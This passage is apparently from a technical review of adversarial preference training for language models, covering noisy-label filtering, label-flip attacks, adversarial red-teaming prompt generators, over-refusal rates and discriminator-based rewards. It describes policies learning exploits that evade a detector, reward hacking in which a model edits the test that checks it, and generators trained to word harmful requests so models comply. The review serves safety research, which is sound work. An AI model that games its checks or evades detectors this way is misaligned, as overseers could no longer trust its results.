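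To compare this with keeping everything, it helps to estimate how many clean pairs a noisy set is worth. Each wrong label cancels a correct one. For pairs of similar quality, with errors unrelated to content, the value is roughly

$$\frac{(\text{correct} - \text{wrong})^2}{\text{total}}.$$

| Sensitivity / specificity | Correct pairs kept | Wrong pairs kept | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
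| No filter | 800 | 200 | 360 |
| 80% / 90% | 720 | 40 | 608 |
| 75% / 75% | 600 | 50 | 465 |
| 60% / 60% | 480 | 80 | 286 |

A discriminator has to be right about two thirds of the time to break even, and one that is right 60% of the time makes the data worse. Its agreement with the labels understates its accuracy because some of the labels are wrong. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a discriminator that identifies the better answer 78% of the time agrees with only 67% of them.

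These figures are for a discriminator whose mistakes are random. Suppose instead that it has learned to favour long answers, and that the shorter answer is better in 100 of the 800 correct pairs. If the 80 correct pairs it discards are all among these, the specificity is still 90%, but the filter has kept only 20 of the pairs that could have corrected the bias towards length. Developers can check for this by comparing discarded and retained pairs on length, topic and other simple features.

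### Keeping every pair under a robust loss

Developers can instead keep every pair and change the loss. Let $m$ be the margin by which the policy or reward model favours the recorded winner, and $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$ the usual loss. If a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the corrected loss

$$\frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

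equals, on average, the loss on clean labels. This removes the bias but makes training noisier. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a margin of zero, each pair pushes 1.67 times as hard as before, including the wrong ones. The correction can't recover information that the flips destroyed, so the 1,000 pairs in the example are still worth about 360 clean ones.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, list rDPO and Dr. DPO among existing versions of DPO for noisy preferences. Their own method prepares for the worst case. It assumes that an adversary may flip each label with a probability of up to $\rho$, which changes the loss on a pair to

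$$\ell(m) + \rho \max(0, m).$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, this loss has its minimum of 0.50 at a margin of 1.39 and rises to 0.65 at a margin of 3, where the ordinary loss is only 0.05, so doubtful labels can no longer push the margin up indefinitely. This has the same effect as softening APO's automatic labels. TPO also protects against changes in the prompts and the mix of user groups, which neither a label filter nor a corrected loss addresses.

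Flipped labels are harder to defend against when an attacker chooses which ones to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the pairs whose flipping would do the most damage, whether or not anyone has flipped them. They study policies in which an answer's log-probability is linear in fixed features, apart from the normalising constant. If $v$ is the difference between the features of the two answers, the gradient is $\beta(\sigma(m) - 1)v$ for a correctly labelled pair and $\beta\sigma(m)v$ for the flipped pair, so flipping a label always changes the gradient by $\beta v$. Developers can therefore rank pairs by the length of $v$ before training, without a discriminator and without knowing which labels are wrong.

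Yang and colleagues flipped the labels of 30% of 160,000 pairs and measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels. When the attack targeted the pairs with the longest $v$, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO and 0.018 with trimming. Trimming helped much less against an attack that aimed at a particular policy. Training on all pairs with a penalty for moving away from the reference gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it only to 0.118. When fewer labels were flipped, trimming could do more harm than good because it also removed good data. The main experiments used a simple policy on 384 text features, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning a large language model.

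Which pairs to drop depends on where the errors come from. Gao, Alon and Metzler's filter drops pairs with similar rewards, where honest labellers are most likely to make mistakes, whereas trimming drops pairs with very different features, where an attacker gains most. In a linear model, a large reward gap requires a large feature difference, so trimming discards many of the pairs that the reward filter keeps.

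### Exploits that the detector misses

A policy that trains against a detector may stop exploiting the reward model, or it may learn exploits that the detector misses. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are exploits that outscore every good answer, and a detector removes 95% of them. One answer in 200 is then an undetected exploit. Best-of-16 sampling selects an undetected exploit on about 8% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 does so on over 99%. Reinforcement learning makes these exploits more common each time it rewards them.

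Wang and colleagues call this evaluator-level exploitation, in which the policy manipulates the evaluator, for instance by concealing its own errors. In a simple example, the policy beat Wiliński and colleagues' frozen discriminator by writing far longer answers.

ARA's Auditor is frozen too. Beigi and colleagues argue that it will remain effective because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, whereas an ordinary policy applies milder pressure. Their ablations partly support this. Reducing the weight on evasion from 0.5 to 0.1, which gave the Auditor less practice, raised code gaming in the final policy from 18.4% to 29.6%. Reducing the store of old exploits from 1,000 to 250 raised it to 25.0%. Doubling the evasion weight to 1.0 reduced gaming only to 17.5% and lowered helpfulness by almost five points.

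But the final policy still games the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning, when the rate was 3.8%. The Auditor may detect some of these exploits but penalise them too little, and it may miss others. Its scores would help to distinguish the two cases. High scores would mean that the policy had found exploits the Auditor misses, and a larger $\gamma$ wouldn't help.

The measures of sycophancy, length and code gaming detect only the exploits they were designed for, so new kinds are harder to rule out. In the broadest check, GPT-4o compared each trained policy with its starting point. On the sycophancy task, it preferred the ARA policy 71.8% of the time and the PPO policy 62.3%. This makes a serious hidden exploit less likely, but a subtle one could fool GPT-4o too.

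The risk depends on how hard the policy optimises against the detector. Filtering a fixed set of pairs once gives the policy no feedback, so the filter's miss rate stays roughly the same. Choosing the best of 16 answers, as IR³ does, adds some optimisation pressure, and a long reinforcement-learning run adds far more. Developers who use a detector as a reward can retrain it on the policy's latest answers, but only with labels from a source the policy isn't optimising against. They can also train a second detector on different data and never use it to train the policy. If the first detector flags fewer exploits while the second flags as many as before, the policy has probably learned to evade the first.

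## Generating harder prompts for preference training

Filters and detectors act on answers to prompts that developers have already collected. If none of those prompts triggers a particular weakness in the policy, no choice of answers or labels will expose it. In the games below, the generator writes the prompts and earns reward when the policy answers them badly, while the policy trains to answer them well. Most of this work concerns safety, where a hard prompt is a harmful request worded so that the policy doesn't refuse it.

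### Why the generator needs a reward for variety

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, proposed Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO). The policy $\pi$ and the prompt generator $\mu$ are separate language models with one objective, which the policy raises and the generator lowers:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big].$$

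Here $R_{\text{div}}$ is higher for prompts that differ from the generator's earlier ones.

Without $R_{\text{div}}$, the generator minimises the weighted average $\sum_x \mu(x)V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers to prompt $x$. This is smallest when all the weight is on the prompt with the lowest $V$, so the best generator writes that one prompt over and over, however many weaknesses the policy has. Training on that prompt may also improve the policy little. If the policy could learn each prompt separately, it would end up answering all of them as well as possible, and the generator would settle on the one whose best possible answer scores lowest, even though the policy could no longer improve its answers to it.

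Zheng and colleagues analyse a version that rewards the generator's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, with weight $\gamma$. The best generator is then $\mu(x) \propto \exp(-V(x)/\gamma)$, where $V(x)$ is the policy's average reward on prompt $x$. Suppose three prompts have average rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the generator writes them 73%, 27% and less than 0.1% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the shares are 48%, 40% and 12%, so it more often writes the prompt that the policy already handles well. In the experiments, a moderate weight on diversity worked best.

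The practical version of $R_{\text{div}}$ penalises similarity to earlier prompts, both in wording (shared runs of one to five words) and in meaning. PPO training alternates between 200 steps for the policy and 400 for the generator. Zheng and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the players' average strategies are within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of a Nash equilibrium, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes exact optimisation in every round, and the practical algorithm keeps the final models instead of the averages.

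In the experiments, a harmful-text classifier supplied the reward. The table shows how often the policy gave a harmful answer to prompts from three datasets.

| Training | Anthropic red-teaming | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Standard PPO | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| GPO without the diversity reward | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| GPO | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

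An adaptive generator barely helped until it was also rewarded for varying its prompts. On the red-teaming data, the share of prompts that drew harmful answers from three other models rose from 45.1% to 48.6% with this diversity reward. When the generator trained against a fixed policy, the same reward lowered that share from 37.7% to 33.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the fixed policy was too easy an opponent.

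### One round of Adversarial Preference Learning

GPO makes prompts but no preference pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, instead make an existing preference dataset harder. Their method, APL, starts from the pairs of chosen and rejected answers ($y_w$ and $y_l$) in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The generator and the policy both start as copies of the reference model. A round has four steps:

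1. The generator writes eight rewrites of each of 1,024 prompts.
2. Each rewrite $x'$ gets a score for how far it shifts the policy towards the rejected answer.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring rewrites become the chosen and rejected outputs in a pair that trains the generator with the DPO loss.
4. The highest-scoring rewrite replaces the original prompt in the policy's own preference pair, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss.

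The score is

$$R(x') = \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x')}{\pi(y_w \mid x')} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x')}.$$

Suppose the policy's log-ratios are $-2$ for rewrite A and 1 for rewrite B, and the reference model's are $-3$ and 4. With $\alpha = 0.2$, A scores $-1.4$ and B scores 0.2, so APL picks B, where the policy currently favours the rejected answer. With $\alpha = 1$, A scores 1 and B scores $-3$, so APL picks A. The policy still favours the chosen answer on A, but it has become worse on A since training began.

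In the first round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so with $\alpha = 1$ every rewrite scores zero and the choice is arbitrary. This may partly explain why $\alpha = 1$ gave the lowest harmlessness win rate against the original model, 65.0%. The best value, 0.2, gave 83.3%, but 0.1 gave only 71.7%. GPT-4o judged only 60 prompts, so the difference between 0.2 and 0.1 is seven wins (50 and 43) and may be partly luck. Wang and colleagues report their main results at the best setting, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

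The score needs no reward model or judge, so the generator has no separate evaluator to exploit. But the score depends on only two fixed answers, so a policy can favour the chosen answer over the rejected one and still write a harmful third answer. The method also doesn't check that the two answers still suit the rewritten prompt.

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 30 rounds. They compared APL with ordinary DPO and with CAPO, which perturbs the numerical representation of a prompt instead of its wording. They also tried a version that scores rewrites with a reward model and one that never trains the generator. These are the results for Mistral:

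| Training | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, hardest attack set | Harmful answers, HH test prompts | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3% | 67.5% | 5.9% | 50.0% |
| DPO | 32.5% | 58.8% | 2.1% | 71.7% |
| CAPO | 33.8% | 53.8% | 1.9% | 70.0% |
| APL, reward model | 22.5% | 48.8% | 0.7% | 76.7% |
| APL, fixed generator | 31.3% | 55.0% | 1.3% | 80.0% |
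| APL | 11.3% | 41.3% | 0.4% | 83.3% |

Training the generator clearly helped against harmful requests, even though its win rate was only two prompts higher than the fixed generator's. General ability fell slightly, from 6.78 to 6.59 on MT-Bench. Llama was already much safer, so it had less to gain. Its rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 7.5% to 6.3%, and its win rate against the original was 56.7% (34 of 60 prompts).

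### A generator that doesn't just want the policy to fail

If the generator's reward is simply the negative of the policy's, the generator can earn reward by making the policy write gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a useful answer. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, avoid this by giving the two models different goals. In their method, AdvGame, the generator rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. The policy should decline the harmful ones, offering safe related information instead, and help with the harmless ones. The generator is rewarded when the policy complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. Gibberish earns the generator nothing, so the game is not zero-sum.

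The generator writes two rewrites of each request, and the policy answers each one twice. A judge model compares the two answers to each rewrite, producing two preference pairs for the policy. The judge then ranks the two rewrites by comparing the better answer to each, producing one pair for the generator. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the request automatically loses to a faithful one, a check that APL lacks. The generator and policy both train with DPO. Moving averages of their recent versions write the prompts and answers, so one unusual update affects the data less.

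The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gives harmful answers to two sets of adversarial prompts, and its general helpfulness score. Self-RedTeam is an earlier zero-sum method in which one model plays both roles.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.3 |
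| AdvGame, fixed generator | 5.1% | 16.6% | 61.8 |
| AdvGame, separate scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 56.3 |
| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 60.6 |

Training the generator halved harmful answers on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The pairwise judge and the moving average mattered more. Paulus and colleagues think policies can exploit a judge's individual scores more easily than its comparisons. They also tested the finished model with three automated attacks that adapted to it. The attacks succeeded on 7% to 25% of requests with the AdvGame version, compared with 45% to 62% with the original Qwen.

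### Training a safety classifier on its mistakes

A safety classifier like the one that supplied GPO's reward can also be trained against a generator. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with about two million texts labelled safe or unsafe, 81% of them in English. An 8-billion-parameter generator writes eight new versions of each text in a chosen language, with instructions to keep the label the same. The 0.5-billion-parameter classifier then labels the new texts. Those it gets wrong are added to its training data, and it is retrained from scratch. The generator is trained with DPO on pairs of a misclassified text (chosen) and a correctly classified one (rejected).

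The filter keeps a text whenever the classifier's prediction differs from the original label, which is a problem if the generator has changed what the text means. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new texts have changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and the classifier is right 90% of the time. It misclassifies 95 of the other 950 texts, which are useful examples. But it also correctly classifies 45 of the changed texts, which enter the training data with the wrong label and make up 32% of the new data. With a classifier that is right 98% of the time, the share would be 72%, so a better classifier needs stricter checks. Deng and colleagues use data filtering and self-judgment to stabilise training, which should reduce such errors.

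On six English benchmarks, the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed harmful texts against false alarms, averaged 74.9. LlamaGuard3, a larger classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters, averaged 63.4, though it did better on two of the six. The comparison also reflects differences in the original training data, so the gains between rounds are more direct evidence that the adversarial game helps. Those gains were largest in Spanish and German, which started with the least data. English made up only 13% of the new texts in the first round, so some of the improvement may come simply from a better balance of languages.

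### Questions with hints

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary requests, such as those for writing and advice. A proposer writes a question $q$ and a hint $h$, and the policy answers the question both with and without the hint. The policy then trains on this pair, with the hinted answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The hint is left out of the training prompt, to teach the policy to answer as though it had been given the hint.

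To find useful questions, the proposer trains with GRPO on a measure of how much less likely the hint makes the policy's unaided answer $a$, averaged over its $T$ tokens:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big].$$

If the average log-probability is $-0.50$ without the hint and $-0.60$ with it, $\delta$ is 0.10. It should be near zero if the question is easy, because the hint adds nothing, or if the hint is useless. But a misleading hint can also change the answer a lot, and G-Zero would still treat the resulting answer as better. Huang and colleagues prove a performance guarantee only by assuming that few of the retained pairs are mislabeled.

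Two penalties discourage shortcuts. Hints lose 0.03 points for every 100 characters beyond 200, and each question loses points equal to the share of the batch that closely resembles it. If 30 questions in a batch of 100 are near copies of one another, each loses 0.30, about six times a typical $\delta$ among the pairs that G-Zero keeps.

The proposer gets a higher reward for a higher $\delta$, but the policy trains only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$. Huang and colleagues argue that in the other half, the hint often gives away the solution or moves the answer too far from what the policy would write. The filter's measured benefit is small. After one round, average performance was 34.96 with the filter, 34.65 without it, and 34.04 when training on only the high-$\delta$ half.

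The G-Zero paper tests its method on Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The baseline, R-Zero, also writes its own questions but relies on majority votes among answers, so it suits mathematics best.

| Training | Qwen, AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen, average | Llama, AlpacaEval (chat) | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 34.0 | 24.1 | 42.8 |
| R-Zero | 13.3 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
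| G-Zero, round 1 | 11.4 | 35.0 | 23.9 | 43.1 |
| G-Zero, round 2 | 12.4 | 35.4 | 27.9 | 43.9 |

The overall gains are modest, and four of the seven scores in the average come from versions of one instruction-following test. But Qwen improved at competition mathematics even though fewer than a tenth of its first-round pairs were about mathematics.

### How far the prompts narrow

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how a generator changes during training without a diversity reward. Tava trained the generator, Qwen2.5-14B, with GRPO and rewarded it only when a prompt drew a harmful answer from the policy, Phi-4-mini. The policy was trained with DPO to prefer a short refusal to each such answer. Each of the 12 rounds updated the generator twice and the policy once.

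To measure variety, Tava had the generator write eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests and calculated the average distance in meaning between prompts for the same request. The table gives this distance as a fraction of its value before training.

| Run | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The generator lost more than a third of its variety in every run, while its success rate against the original policy rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the loss of variety. Measuring variety early can also mislead, because in two of the runs it first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value. Tava decided to stop after seeing interim results, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but the three runs gave closely similar results.

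These prompts all started from a fixed list of requests, as in APL and AdvGame. Such a list keeps the generator from abandoning whole topics, but it didn't stop the prompts on each topic from becoming more alike. Wang and colleagues say that training made APL's generator produce more varied prompts, but they base this on sample prompts, not a measurement.

### Refusing harmless requests

A policy that refuses every prompt would get a perfect score under GPO's safety reward. Other methods can also encourage blanket refusal when they train the policy only on harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that APL increases false refusals. On XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, they report that Mistral's refusal rate rose from 20.0% to 40.9% with APL and to 29.3% with ordinary DPO.

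The true increase in refusals of harmless prompts may be smaller. The paper describes the test as 250 harmless prompts, but 40.9% (reported as 40.89%) isn't a possible result for 250 prompts. All of the Mistral figures match a whole number of refusals out of 450, the size of the full XSTest, which also includes 200 unsafe requests that a model should refuse. If the figures cover all 450 prompts, some of the additional refusals were correct.

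AdvGame also trains on harmless requests, which preserved compliance better in Qwen than in Llama-3.1-8B. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts, Qwen's compliance fell from 100% to 94.4%, and Llama's from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues call the overall loss of compliance slight, which is fair only for Qwen. The two runs used different generators and judges, so the policy model itself may not be the cause of the difference.

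In Tava's experiment, each round included up to 32 pairs that ranked an ordinary helpful answer above a refusal, alongside up to 64 pairs from successful attacks. By the end, the three policies refused two, zero and one more of 56 harmless prompts than before. But these prompts were everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart from attacks. Harmless prompts that resemble the generator's output are a harder test, and even XSTest's prompts may not resemble it closely enough. Llama's compliance on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0% in the same AdvGame run that made it refuse nearly a third of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

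## Using the discriminator's score directly during training

A generator of harder prompts produces data that developers can save, inspect and reuse. A discriminator can also train the policy directly, without adding to a preference dataset. The policy writes an answer, and the discriminator's score serves as the reward for the policy's next update. The discriminator keeps training too, so the policy has little time to exploit any one version of it. But this means the policy's reward keeps changing, which also made the original generative adversarial networks hard to train.

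### Checking an answer against its prompt

*GAPO* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to follow detailed constraints using Generative Adversarial Policy Optimization. The model's main task was to write product descriptions that include every fact in a list and no others.

Gu and colleagues keep the answer and change the prompt so that the answer breaks a constraint, rather than pairing two answers to one prompt. One of their prompts asks for a description of a pet backpack that weighs 750 grams. If the prompt said 900 grams, the same description would be wrong. Because the answers are identical, a discriminator can't separate the two examples by style or length and has to compare the answer with the prompt.

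The discriminator is Longformer, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that reads the prompt and answer in both directions, whereas most language models read only left to right. It estimates the probability that the answer fits the prompt. In a warm-up phase, it trains on answers paired with their original prompts (label 1) and with altered prompts (label 0). The discriminator and the policy then take turns training. The discriminator trains on the same examples plus the policy's latest answers to the original prompts, which are all labelled 0. The policy trains with PPO, using the discriminator's output as its reward. A policy answer is labelled 0 even if it meets every constraint, so GAPO shares APO's labelling error.

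Gu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B. Another Longformer model, GPT-4o and three human experts judged the product descriptions. The last column shows the share of IFEval instructions the model followed.

| Training | Longformer judge | GPT-4o judge | Human judges | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 75.4 | 45 | 57.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 82.6 | 60 | 78.3% |
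| DPO | 12.5 | 5.4 | 0 | 33.3% |
| PPO, fixed reward model | 89.4 | 89.7 | 81 | 75.6% |
| GAPO | 95.4 | 90.2 | 89 | 83.9% |

The Longformer judge is the same kind of model as the discriminator, so it may share weaknesses that the policy learned to exploit. GAPO and PPO were almost equal in GPT-4o's evaluation but clearly different in the human experts' evaluation. The IFEval percentages correspond to 180 instructions, of which GAPO followed 151, ten more than plain fine-tuning and 15 more than PPO.

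DPO did much worse than no training at all, so comparing GAPO with it is not very informative about how good GAPO is. Gu and colleagues blame left-to-right models, which they think are bad at noticing mismatches between a prompt and an answer. But they list a left-to-right model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, as PPO's reward model, and PPO did well. A more likely reason is that DPO had to treat the same answer as good under one prompt and bad under a nearly identical one. It can widen the gap between the answer's probabilities under the two prompts by making the answer less likely under both. DPO's learning rate was also 200 times higher on IFEval than on the product descriptions, which may have contributed.

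The altered prompts helped more than the adversarial updates. With 6,600 training examples, switching from ordinary preference pairs to altered prompts raised PPO's score from the Longformer judge by 10.9 points and GAPO's by 12.5. Switching from PPO to GAPO added 4.4 points with ordinary pairs and 6.0 with altered prompts. This smaller gain could come from the adversarial updates or from the choice of reward model, because GAPO's also differed from PPO's in type and size.

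By the end of training, the reward models scored the policy's answers between 0.2 and 0.95. The scores had levelled off, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign of balance. However, an ideal discriminator that couldn't tell the policy's answers from the examples would score them between 1/2 and 2/3, depending on the mix of examples in its training, so a reward model that gives 0.95 has not kept up with the policy.

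### A critic that explains its choice

GAPO's discriminator produces only a number, whereas the critic in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) writes out its reasoning before it decides. The paper's method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), needs questions with expert answers, but not preference labels or the expert's reasoning. The policy reasons about a question and then answers it. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, but not the policy's reasoning. It either picks one answer as the expert's or declares a tie.

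| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

With these tie rewards, which Cai and colleagues used for mathematics, the critic maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. A policy as good as the expert then consistently gets a reward of 0.6. Without ties, it would get 0 or 1 at random, and training would reinforce some of its answers over others for no reason.

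One language model plays both roles and trains on both with GRPO. Cai and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and the expert answers came from GPT-5. DeepMath contains about 103,000 maths problems, from which they used only the final answers. The poetry task uses about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, with matching prompts that GPT-5 wrote. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the human one.

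| Training | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | DeepMath, Qwen2.5-7B | Poetry wins, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for making the expert's answer likely | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic check | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

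The DPO runs resembled SPIN and started from the fine-tuned model. Their accuracy on Countdown fell from 40.4% after one round to 32.2% after three. RARO used the same expert answers and did much better on all three tasks.

In mathematics, though, the critic sees the correct answer and can often just check whether the policy's answer matches, which is closer to marking with an answer key than the paper's title suggests. The critic also probably declared ties on many wrong answers. In the experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its tie rate settled at about 70%, while the policy solved only 41% of the DeepMath test problems.

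The poetry result is better evidence for tasks without an answer key, but it depends on a single machine judge. Cai and colleagues also used the finished critic to pick the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament. This raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.5% to 68.4%, so the critic could compare two of the policy's own answers even though every pair it trained on included an expert answer. In poetry, the win rate stayed at 25.0% with the tournament. The critic may have learned to tell the policy's poems from human ones without learning which of the policy's poems is best.

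### When online imitation can beat fine-tuning

In theory, RARO and fine-tuning have the same goal. Cai and colleagues start from the likelihood of the expert's answers, which fine-tuning also maximises, and ask which reward $r_\phi$ would lead a KL-penalised policy to maximise it. The gradient for the reward is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a, q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a, q)\big]\Big),$$

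where $q$ is the question and $a$ an answer. Training raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of policy answers until the two balance. The derivation covers a critic that judges one answer at a time, and the paired comparison and the tie rewards are practical additions to it.

Any advantage of online imitation must therefore come from something that prevents fine-tuning from minimising its loss exactly. The cloning result that Zeng and colleagues cite also assumes exact minimisation.

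Missing reasoning is one such obstacle. The probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid q)\, \pi(a \mid q, z).$$

Suppose a model reasons step by step on 10% of its attempts at a problem and guesses on the rest. It gives the expert's answer 90% of the time when it reasons and 5% of the time when it guesses. The total probability of the expert's answer is $0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135$, and the best way to raise it is to reason more often. Fine-tuning on bare answers can't teach this, because nobody can compute the sum over all possible reasoning and the data contain no reasoning to copy. Reinforcement learning samples some reasoning and reinforces whatever led to a good answer.

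The Countdown results fit this explanation. The fine-tuned model scored 40.7% however many tokens it could use, while RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, 54.4% with 2,048 and 61.3% with 4,096. Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned models on reasoning that the starting model had written to justify each expert answer. The 7B model trained this way scored 48.6% on DeepMath, better than with fine-tuning on answers alone. Reasoning from a stronger model might have narrowed the gap to RARO further, so the results support online imitation mainly where the demonstrations omit the reasoning.

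The model's limited capacity is another obstacle. Suppose the expert gives answer X half the time and Y the other half, and a small model can only become one of the two models below. The last column shows the average score from an ideal discriminator, $D = p_{\text{expert}}/(p_{\text{expert}} + p_{\text{model}})$, retrained for each model.

| Model | X | Y | Nonsense | Fine-tuning loss | Average discriminator score |
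|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2.31 | 0.34 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 1.61 | 0.29 |

Fine-tuning favors B because its loss rises steeply when any expert answer becomes unlikely. Training with the discriminator favors A because the discriminator scores only what the model writes. When the model can't match the expert, online imitation can therefore produce a better model, but with less varied answers, since A almost never gives answer Y.

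### Correct answers that resemble human work

Learning only from demonstrations wastes information when an automatic check exists. But a check measures only part of what people want. A program can pass every test after a needless rewrite of the whole file. *Right in the Right Way* combines the two sources in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). The policy trains with GRPO on the reward

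$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes}] \cdot D\big(\phi(y), x\big).$$

$D$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to the answer being a demonstration rather than the policy's output. The function $\phi$ determines what the discriminator sees. For programs, it removes the model's reasoning, and for stories, it replaces the text with a short description of plot, style and tone.

Multiplying the reward for passing by the discriminator's score, rather than adding the two, matters when the check has a flaw. In one task, Countdown-Code, the model returns both its solution to an arithmetic puzzle and the test file that checks it, so it can pass by changing the test. Suppose passing earns 1, the discriminator gives such a hack 0.02 and an honest attempt 0.5, and the model solves 20% of the puzzles honestly. Adding them gives a hack 1.02 and an honest attempt 0.70 on average, while multiplying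 gives 0.02 and 0.10, so hacking earns more than honest attempts only when the two are added. In the experiments, multiplying also worked better than adding on this task, while the two methods did about equally well on bug fixing.

Using the discriminator's score $D$ as the reward for correct answers keeps every reward between 0 and 1. The alternative, $\log\big(D/(1-D)\big)$, would be negative for any answer with $D$ below 1/2. At $D = 0.2$, a correct answer would receive $-1.39$ and a wrong one zero, so the policy would learn to give wrong answers. When $D$ is the reward and the discriminator is ideal, the expected reward is the pass rate times a measure (at most 1/2) of how closely the passing answers match the demonstrations.

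The researchers compared VARL with reinforcement learning on the check alone:

| Task and model | What VARL changed | What the check alone did |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with small edits like those of human programmers | Similar accuracy, but the policy tended to rewrite whole programs |
| Writing stories, Llama-3.1-8B | Wins over human stories rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly more wins, but over half the stories had an ominous tone, against 10% of human ones |
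| Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with about 1% hacking | The policy learned to change the test |

In story writing, the check was whether Gemini judged the model's story better than the human one. GPT-5.5 made the final comparison, which reduces the risk that the policy had only learned to score well with Gemini. In bug fixing, a policy trained with the discriminator alone kept its edits small but didn't fix more bugs. The discriminator could not replace the tests, because correctness is harder to see in a program than the size of an edit.

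On Countdown-Code, a KL penalty didn't prevent hacking. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning led to hacking rates above 96% at all three penalty strengths, including zero. A hacked answer can reuse most of the ordinary wording, so the penalty for it is small. The discriminator takes the whole file as input and can learn that a changed test is typical of the policy's output.

The demonstrations for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them also hacked the test. If the policy hacks half the time, an ideal discriminator gives a hack a score of $0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17$ and an honest solution 0.64. If the policy hacks only 1% of the time, the hack gets 0.91 and the honest solution 0.48, so an ideal discriminator would push the hacking rate back up towards 10%. In practice the rate stayed near 1%, perhaps because the policy seldom tried a hack by then. Developers can't count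 on the rate staying low and would do better to remove the demonstrations that hack before training.

### Comparing the models' internal representations

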